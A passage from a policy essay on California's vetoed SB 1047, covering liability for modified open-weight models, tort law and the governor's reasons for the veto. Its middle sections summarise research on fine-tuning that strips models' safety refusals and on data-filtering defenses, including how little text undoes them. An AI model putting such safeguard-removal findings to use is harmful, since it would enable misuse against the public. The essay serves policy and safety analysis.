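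Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce the act. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that the act gave private individuals no right to sue under it. Victims could still have sued a developer for negligence under existing law. Mowshowitz expected the published protocols to help victims by showing what a company had promised to do. Someone who modified a model into a weapon had no duties as a developer under SB 1047, but could still have faced prosecution and lawsuits under existing law.

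The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. The violation had to have caused death, bodily harm, or harm to or theft of property, unless it posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the scale of a critical harm, so a violation that injured one person could have been enough.

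The act was less clear about how to calculate the penalty for a modifier that had become a developer, because it did not specify whether the cost of the original training counted. If a company spent $40 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $100 million to train, 10 percent could mean $4 million or $14 million.

The Attorney General could have sought monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees in addition to the penalty. Damages could have been much larger than the penalty. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused no mass casualties counted as a critical harm only if it did at least $500 million of damage, fifty times the maximum first penalty on a $100 million model. If a group of companies had unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability, and that structure would have frustrated recovery, a court could have made each affiliate liable for the whole amount.

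A court could also have issued an injunction before anyone was hurt. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives the example of ordering a developer to fix a serious vulnerability before continuing to distribute a model commercially. For an open-weight model, such an order could have stopped the developer from distributing more copies but would not have affected those already downloaded.

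A developer could not have used a contract to pass its liability to whoever modified its model. The bill would have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation, or that shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. This applied to "contracts of adhesion," the take-it-or-leave-it terms that accompany most software. The developer could still have prohibited dangerous uses in an open license and cut off hosted customers who ignored the prohibition, but it could not have enforced a clause requiring everyone who downloaded the weights to cover its penalties and damages. It could probably still have bought ordinary liability insurance, because an insurer does not take on the risk in exchange for using the model.

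## Should the original developer be liable for what others make of its model?

The case for holding the original developer liable is strongest when the developer could have found a danger before release and had a reasonable way to reduce it. The case is much weaker when a modifier added the danger, or when an attacker could have done the same harm just as easily with another model. American negligence law already takes a roughly similar approach, but it is unclear how courts would treat a disaster involving a modified open-weight model.

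Few people in the dispute over SB 1047 wanted developers to pay for every harm. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that he had rejected "automatic liability for damage caused," which lawyers call strict liability. The two sides mostly disagreed about how much care a developer owes before release, and whether a law requiring that care would do more harm than good.

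### The case for upstream responsibility

Supporters of liability point out that the developer creates the dangerous capability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told The Logic that openly releasing big models is like selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain, because "bad actors can then fine-tune them." Redirecting a frontier model also costs far less than building one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this view some technical support. They conclude from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove after the original training produces it, and that later training mostly makes existing capabilities usable.

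The best reply is that these capabilities are general. A model that can find flaws in software helps people repair it as well as attack it. Some people who modify a model also add capabilities, using specialist data or software tools that the developer never supplied. So the premise is strong when someone only removes a model's refusals, but weaker when they teach it something new.

Supporters also argue that the developer can test for danger before release. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes a statement, signed by Hinton and employees of leading AI companies, that such testing is "feasible and appropriate." Wiener told Representative Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to mitigate any they found.

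In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that even leading researchers were unsure what harms models might cause and disagreed about how to protect them. His doubt that anyone knew how to protect models was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since tested modified versions of their own models.

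Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned internal versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even these versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuned versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below that level. Compared with other open models, they might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available to the public.

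The AI company Thinking Machines ran similar tests on its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models offered. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release.

A developer can test for what a modifier might do, but a test shows only what one team managed to get out of the model with the methods of the time. Comparing the model with existing open models can also miss risk, because if every company asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last open model released, small increases can add up to a large one. Thinking Machines calls such a comparison "important but not sufficient."

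Another argument is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, made this argument in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), a reply to one of the bill's critics. He cites an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but, he writes, "the model is released and we can never go back."

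The developer controls the decision to release its model, even if it loses control of the model afterward. Opponents can cite that loss of control as an argument against liability, since the law usually hesitates to hold people responsible for things they no longer control. But because a release cannot be undone, the developer has good reason to take more care over it and to release in stages. Thinking Machines proposes starting with hosted access for a limited group, then opening monitored access to everyone, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it.

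The last argument for holding the original developer liable is that it is more likely to be able to pay. In his open letter, Wiener describes the bill's targets as "large and well-resourced developers." A modifier may be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt, leaving victims with nobody else to sue. According to an article in Lawfare, the threat of judgments and settlements can also push AI companies toward safer practices. That threat works best on a company with assets to lose.

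Ability to pay is the weakest of the four premises. It makes a claim against a careless developer more useful, but it is not evidence that the developer was careless. Large developers also may not always be rich companies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that SB 1047 would cover universities if public investment ever let them train large enough models.

### The case against

One objection is that the modifier, not the developer, chooses the harmful use. Li (2024) makes it in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, the op-ed to which Bengio was replying. Li complains that in the event of misuse the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer." Ng wrote in TIME that an AI provider cannot determine how others use its technology.

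But more than one party can be legally at fault. If a hotel leaves its master keys on the front desk and a thief uses one, the thief is guilty of theft and the hotel may still have been negligent. Li's summary also overstates how strict the bill was, since the original developer would not have been liable for misuse unless it had breached a duty.

Li's second objection was that developers cannot "predict every possible use of their model." Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open reply to the op-ed, answered that SB 1047 did not require this. It required reasonable safeguards against specific, severe harms. This is a good answer for safeguard removal, because a developer can foresee that someone will try to make its model stop refusing, even if it can't foresee that someone will adapt the model to design fishing equipment.

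Ng made a better version of the objection: a developer might take precautions it sincerely believes are reasonable, and a jury might decide years later, when opinion about AI has changed, that they were not. Knowing that a disaster happened also makes it look more predictable than it was. Brookings published the opposing view, that developers already owe reasonable care and SB 1047 largely clarified what this meant. Even so, a developer could have followed every available standard and still lost in court. A legislature could meet Ng's objection by protecting developers that pass specified tests, but it would have to keep the tests up to date.

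Critics also feared that liability would discourage open release. Ng argued that open models give large companies some competition and let academic researchers find and fix safety problems. Li worried that computer science students would have nothing suitable to study. This fear is economically plausible, because a company that gives a model away receives only a small part of the benefit to the public. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a model that would do far more good than damage.

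Bengio replied that open source is not "an end in itself that is always good." According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener was trying to encourage the original developer to take precautions without unduly burdening open development, for example by exempting cheap fine-tuning. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Bryan Choi (2026) argues on legal grounds against any special exemption for open source. Choi compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits because they did good works, and argues that generosity and public benefit do not excuse anyone from taking care.

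Choi shows why an open developer should not be immune, but does not show that liability would leave open release unharmed. The extent of the harm depends on the legal standard. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm regardless of the model's benefits to others. Negligence lets a court weigh those benefits when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, which is one reason given for preferring it for AI models in a law article summarized by The ALI Adviser.

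A related objection is that criminals will get a powerful open model somewhere, whatever one developer does. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes this as a main argument of open-weight supporters in 2026, who add that good people can use such models to defend themselves. The argument is persuasive for a model similar to those already available, but it doesn't help the first developer to release something much more dangerous, because criminals have no equivalent to download until that release.

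Ng's most general objection was that the law should regulate uses instead of tools. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and *Blenders Versus Bombs* argues that making the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb would also deprive society of the blender and the dialysis machine. Ng credits the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the underlying point that safety is a property of applications, not of models.

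Laws against harmful uses are necessary, but hacking is already a crime, and the threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects never to be caught. Governments therefore also control access to some dangerous materials, such as explosives. Ng's motor analogy and Hinton's nuclear weapon analogy differ on the factual question of how much the tool adds to what its user could already do. A motor adds very little to a bomb because a bomb maker can buy one anywhere, whereas a model that let a novice do an expert's work would add a great deal.

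The evidence on cybersecurity has moved toward Hinton's side since 2024. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Anthropic did not release that model's weights, but open models have tended to follow closed ones within a year.

### Can a developer make safeguards last?

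Liability for fine-tuned versions is easier to justify if the original developer can guard against harmful fine-tuning without withholding the weights. Ng wrote in 2024 that there was no known defense against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safety training, and there is still none against fine-tuning that removes its refusals.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one of the counted attacks raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to be harder to misuse, one of them by simulating tampering during training.

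Published claims about defenses against hostile fine-tuning have often been too optimistic. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the developers of these defenses reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defenses withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them.

Filtering the training data works better, because it is harder to get a model to reveal something it never learned, whether by prompting or further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged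 documents, and the researchers put back those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it to them, and no defense in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The longest fine-tuning attacks took only about 17 hours on two chips, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the models would hold up against an attacker with a large budget.

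Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to dividing the computing power by only about 30. The token-filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite concern that a model might need to recognize a subject to refuse to discuss it.

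The newest approach also uses the removed documents, to train the model away from their content. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, first removed the most medical documents from the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's predictions back to the level of an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

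| Defense | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with the size of the model, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. That is encouraging, since frontier models are far larger. But the researchers trained their largest model on roughly 20 billion tokens, and by this measure an attacker could undo the strongest defense in the table with about 0.01% as much text, though some loss of medical ability remained on other tests.

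Another method concentrates risky knowledge in chosen parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this method removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and damaged its other knowledge less than filtering did. The developer can also keep the complete model for trusted users and release the reduced one, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out.

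These studies make it harder for a developer to argue that it could have done nothing, at least about biology. They do not yet show that any of these methods would protect a frontier model, because the experiments used small models and stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, because it draws heavily on the same programming skill that makes a model useful, while much dangerous biology depends on particular laboratory findings that a developer can remove. A modifier who undid any of these defenses would probably use far too little computing to reach SB 1047's threshold for becoming a developer.

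### What existing law already requires

A person injured by a model can already sue its developer. Wiener's open letter points out that California's Civil Code requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, physical harm or property damage, whatever the size of the model. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that no American law exempts software in general from such liability. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites only from liability for what their users post.

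In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener told the two investment firms that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law." The bill was narrower, but the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the bill's duties would have added to existing ones.

*Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research organization RAND, lists the elements of negligence as duty, breach, factual causation and proximate cause. The victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the breach and the harm were connected closely enough to justify liability. Foreseeability matters throughout, but the developer generally needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about.

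A deliberate crime by someone else can break the causal connection, and lawyers then call the crime a superseding cause. Companies have an interest in this doctrine. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* describes how Tesla pointed to the driver's conduct as the more immediate cause of a fatal 2016 crash involving its Autopilot system. Usually, a crime does not excuse an earlier careless act if the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. Even so, courts sometimes refuse to hold a defendant liable for enabling a crime that the defendant could have foreseen. States differ on this for guns and may well differ on it for AI.

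Victims might also sue under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods, so a victim would first have to show that a model is a product. A second Lawfare article argues that AI should count as one because of the scale of the harm it can cause.

The victim would then face the rule on substantial modification. A manufacturer is generally responsible only for a product that reaches the user without substantial change, but states apply this rule differently. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-molding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design, despite evidence that it had known about the alteration. In *Liriano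 v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its safety guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the dangers of foreseeable modifications. California's standard jury instructions are less generous to manufacturers, requiring them to show that the modification was so extraordinary that they could not reasonably have foreseen it.

These rules suit a machine with one owner better than a model that several parties handle in turn. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, proposes treating development, fine-tuning and deployment separately, and sees the European Union's rules on substantial modification as a step in that direction. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) includes a more modest option, in which legislators clarify how existing tort law applies to modified models without imposing new duties. It notes that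 the original developer and the modifier can also divide the risk by contract, which is practical with a business customer but not with a stranger who downloads the weights.

Recent scholarship is more favorable to negligence than much of the earlier writing on AI. In an article summarized by The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that negligence is flexible enough to cover open release, poor security for model weights, and entrusting a model to the wrong person. But Ramakrishnan warns that liability after the fact can be "in certain respects perverse," because it may discourage developers from investigating risks. A company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating risks properly.

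### A stripped model and an attack on hospitals

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities but refuses to help with attacks. A hobbyist removes the refusals and posts the altered model online. A criminal group uses it to shut down a hospital network for a week. Several patients die, and the hospitals lose $300 million.

The criminals are clearly liable if anyone can find them. The hobbyist may also be liable, since misuse was an obvious result of publishing a model altered this way. But a hobbyist is unlikely to have $300 million, so the families and the hospitals would probably sue the company as well.

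To show that it had not breached its duty of care, the company could not rely on having trained the model to refuse, because by late 2026 it should know that refusals in open-weight models do not last. A court would want to know whether the company had tested a version without refusals and what it had found. If that version could attack hospitals far better than any model already available, releasing the weights would look careless, especially if the company could have offered hosted access first. As under SB 1047, careful tests that had shown little danger would be a good defense.

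The claim could fail on factual causation even if the company had been careless. The victims would have to show that the criminals would probably have failed without this model. The company would reply that the criminals could have used several other open models instead. Old test results comparing the models could be the most important evidence. Investigators would also have to establish which model the criminals had used.

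If the victims overcame that obstacle, the company would argue that two other parties had made independent choices, one to remove the model's safeguards and the other to attack. Both choices were foreseeable, and they are what makes releasing such a model risky. The victims would have the better argument under the usual rule, but a court reluctant to hold companies liable for other people's crimes might still rule against them.

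Product liability would probably help the victims less in New York than in California. A New York court could treat the removal of refusals like the hole in the safety gate and reject a design claim. A failure-to-warn claim would not help much either, because a warning would not have stopped the criminals. In California, the company could hardly argue that removing refusals was extraordinary, but the victims would still have to prove that the model was a product and that it was defective when released.

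Even a successful claim might not cover most of the loss. Courts generally do not let people sue a stranger in negligence for purely financial harm. The patients' families could seek damages for the deaths, but the hospitals might recover little of their $300 million loss unless the attack had also damaged their property.

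## Why were SB 1047 and similar bills rejected?

Governor Newsom wrote that he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, did not account for the settings in which people use them, and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. Business groups, technology companies and members of Congress objected to the shutdown duty and to responsibility for modified models, but Newsom did not.

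### The votes and the August amendments

The bill had broad support in the legislature. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records a vote of 48 to 16 for the final version on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. In the Assembly, two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, crossed party lines to vote for the bill, while Evan Low, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, voted against it.

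Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 27 in the 40-seat Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override but was six votes short of that threshold in the Assembly, where no vote was recorded for about a fifth of the seats.

The last major amendments came on August 15, and Anthropic had suggested a number of them. Earlier drafts would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener dropped the penalty in these amendments, even though the jail claim was overstated. As Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains, a conviction would have required proof that someone willfully stated something they knew to be false.

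Another amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Requiring a developer to give assurance that its model is safe may seem to demand a promise about the result, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Calvin explained the change by saying that nobody could foresee every harm.

Wiener also gave up the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers. The existing Government Operations Agency would instead have handled its main duties of updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The amended bill no longer required developers to specify their tests before training a model, only to record them before release. It also dropped a requirement that developers charge all customers on a uniform price schedule.

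Some changes went against the industry. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to the state. The bill kept the shutdown duty but no longer named a full shutdown or deletion of a model among the orders a court could make.

### What the companies wanted

In an August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it was a state bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. He said federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. He thought states should stick to narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

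Kwon did not mention the shutdown duty or the rules on fine-tuning. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, since Kwon objected to giving the Attorney General and a new state board responsibility for weapons risks, but not to anything developers would have had to do. Two former OpenAI researchers also wrote a letter criticizing the company's opposition, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

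The best answer to OpenAI was that Congress was not going to act in 2024, even though there is a good case for federal regulation of frontier AI. Wiener said that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks." More than two years later, it still has no comparable statute on frontier models. Kwon had also pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence of federal progress, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

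Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI but, unlike OpenAI, narrowly favored the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version his company had proposed. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but he was not certain and did not ask the governor to sign it.

Amodei was more positive about one of the disputed provisions. He saw it as a benefit that companies like his might "share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks," with their liability tied to the quality of their safety protocols. He believed the original developer could greatly reduce misuse by others. Anthropic had less to lose from such a rule than Meta did, because it kept its weights private and could monitor its customers, but it still expected to bear this responsibility and thought it could manage it.

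His remaining worries were mostly about enforcement. He objected that the state could issue binding rules for auditors, who would have to check compliance with a standard as vague as reasonable care, and that the Attorney General could seek an injunction before anyone had been harmed. He also criticized the customer checks at data centers, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. He did not list the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models among his concerns.

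Meta opposed SB 1047 in a June letter from Rob Sherman, a policy executive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to being required to meet standards that did not exist. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a newsletter, reports that he also argued developers would be liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing.

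Sherman was right that the industry had no agreed benchmarks for the safety testing the bill required. This was a serious problem for the June draft, under which a developer had to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" of safety. It mattered less after the August amendments, because a court would have looked at how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, which a developer can do without agreed benchmarks.

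Business groups objected most directly to both disputed provisions. CalChamber (2024) and its coalition partners argued in March that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they did not control, which would impede open release. They wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable instead. In August, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith but argued that it still regulated "model development instead of misuse."

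Supporters presented the bill as modest. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. Besides Hinton and Bengio, its backers included Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from companies claiming to have their interests at heart.

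### Why eight House Democrats asked for a veto

Members of Congress rarely intervene in state legislation, but some from the governor's own party opposed SB 1047. Representative Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in an August 7 letter to Wiener that nobody could yet test reliably for the dangers the bill addressed (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also thought that Wiener was neglecting demonstrated harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, in favor of hypothetical ones.

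Lofgren specifically criticized the shutdown duty, writing that kill switches "sound good in theory" but that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Fei-Fei Li made a similar argument about programmers. CalChamber quotes her as saying that they would be "much more hesitant to write code and collaborate" if they feared that someone would delete the software they had built on.

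This objection would apply to hosted models even without SB 1047, because a company that builds on one already depends on a developer that can withdraw it. Many companies accept that risk. SB 1047 might have increased it slightly, because developers would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and then follow them. For open-weight models, the fear would have been justified if the shutdown duty had extended to downloaded copies. But seven weeks before Lofgren wrote, the Assembly committee had proposed limiting the duty to copies that the developer controlled.

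Lofgren had better evidence on open release. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had advised the government to monitor open-weight models for now rather than restrict them. Lofgren expected developers to stop publishing weights if they were liable for what others did with them. Her prediction depends on how strictly courts would have applied the reasonable care standard.

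On August 15 she and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they called it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do," though the bill did not require complete control. The members sent their letter on the day an Assembly committee adopted the last major amendments, so they could hardly have taken those changes into account. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that they expected "very little public safety benefit" from the bill.

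Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still opposed the amended bill. They praised the new public reporting requirements but told the Assembly's speaker that California could not keep dangerous open models out, because someone would release them in another state and Californians would download them. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

The bill would have applied to any company that did business in California, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving to Nevada. The argument that developers could avoid the bill is stronger for foreign companies. A Chinese company with no business in the state could publish a model that anyone in Los Angeles could download, and a California court would have had little power over it. Physical controls are also no use against a cyberattack, which needs only a computer.

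Encode Justice replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising for members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI to try to obstruct a state. Wiener rejected the idea that the harms were hypothetical, telling KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. The evidence that it would was thin in 2024. For hacking, it is much stronger now, given what Claude Mythos Preview could do less than two years after the veto. Amodei had told Newsom that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years.

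### The governor's reasons

Newsom did not usually comment on bills before they reached him, so the main evidence of what he thought is his September 29 message, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). In it, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security" about how well the state was controlling AI.

The risk of giving people a false sense of security is a weak reason to reject a safety law, because almost every such law covers only part of a problem. For example, rules for airliners do not persuade people that small drones are harmless. SB 1047 would have misled people only if they thought it covered every dangerous model, and the governor could have told them that it did not. The veto also left them with less protection. Legal Dive reports that Wiener said companies building powerful AI now faced "no binding restrictions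 from U.S. policymakers."

Newsom did not apply his argument to the shutdown duty, where it would have been stronger. Someone who hears that a law requires a "full shutdown" capability could easily assume that it would stop every copy of a model, but SB 1047 would not have stopped downloaded or stolen copies.

Newsom's better reason for doubting the thresholds was that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. For example, a model trained only on biological data can be useful for designing proteins even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute has also become a poorer guide to danger since 2024.

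A state agency would have updated the bill's compute threshold every year, but this answers only half of the objection because the agency could not have lowered the cost threshold. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature passed another one.

Still, the possibility that small models are dangerous is a reason to add rules for them rather than to leave large models unregulated, and Newsom did not propose any rule for small models. The narrow scope he criticized had also made the bill easier for small companies to accept. Legislators had deliberately narrowed the first draft, which could have covered cheaper models, and Wiener used the narrower scope to reassure startups.

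Newsom also objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments," made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

Newsom's least convincing objection was that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which a model is used. Risk often does depend on the setting, since a model that summarizes restaurant reviews can do less harm than the same model deciding who gets a loan or an organ transplant, but the catastrophes in SB 1047 do not fit this pattern well. Someone planning a biological attack could ask for help from an ordinary chatbot at home, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot know before release where people will use it. The bill also did not impose separate requirements on each basic function. A developer had to assess and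 protect its model, but a business that used the model to answer customers' emails had no duties unless it trained or fine-tuned a covered model itself.

The setting did matter for the shutdown duty, but there the bill already told developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure.

Finally, Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities," by which he seems to have meant a study of what AI could do and how fast it was improving. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. He cited guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and his own administration's studies of the risk to California's infrastructure, but did not say what findings would have been enough.

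This was Newsom's strongest argument at the time, because no known model was large enough for the bill to cover, researchers disagreed about how to test for dangerous abilities, and a bad rule can be hard to repeal. Lofgren welcomed the veto in similar terms, calling for rules "based on empirical data and fit for purpose" in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024).

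Amodei agreed that methods for reducing risk were changing quickly and often resembled scientific research more than established practice, but he drew a different conclusion. He wanted a law that required companies to have a safety process without prescribing its contents, and he thought the amended bill came fairly close. Mowshowitz put this more bluntly in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, writing that the bill mostly required companies to have a policy, tell the public what it was "and then follow it."

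SB 1047 would also have produced some of the evidence that Newsom wanted. Without such a law, companies could choose what to reveal, but the bill would have required developers to report incidents, submit to audits, and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Developers would also have had to consider the AI Safety Institute's guidance, so the bill did not compete with the institute's work.

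In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared." Newsom had partly accepted this point in his SB 1047 veto message, where he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His demand for evidence is a persuasive objection to detailed technical rules that might soon be out of date, but a much weaker one to requiring developers to be able to shut down their own models, because they can see why that might be useful without a forecast of AI progress.

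### What Newsom did not object to

Newsom's veto message did not object to the shutdown duty or mention derivatives, fine-tuning, open-source models or developers' liability. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the shutdown requirement as limited to models that companies "directly control," but the criticisms it quoted from Newsom were about the bill's scope.

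The governor and the bill's best-known opponents therefore had fairly different complaints:

| Objection | Newsom | OpenAI | House Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown duty would do damage | No | No | Yes |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | No | No | Yes |
| The federal government should regulate this instead | Mostly rejected it | Yes | Yes |
| The evidence or science is too immature | Yes | No | Yes |
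| Smaller models may be equally dangerous | Yes | No | No |
| The bill could harm innovation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two phrases in Newsom's veto message might relate to SB 1047's rules on modified models, but neither is good evidence that he vetoed the bill because of them. His sentence about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" could include a worry about open-source developers. His call for severe consequences for "bad actors" might mean that he preferred to punish people who misuse a model, but it could equally refer to careless companies. He may also have had reasons that he left out of the public message.

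Although Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he accepted parts of Wiener's case. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted," along with proactive guardrails. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, which had been OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it was based on evidence and science. He then asked a group of experts what such an approach should contain. He had never publicly rejected a shutdown duty, so his support for shutdown powers in 2026 was less of a reversal than it might appear.

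### A different outcome in New York

A governor can also reject part of a bill without vetoing it, as Governor Hochul did with New York's RAISE Act. She signed it on the condition that legislators bring it closer to the law California had already enacted.

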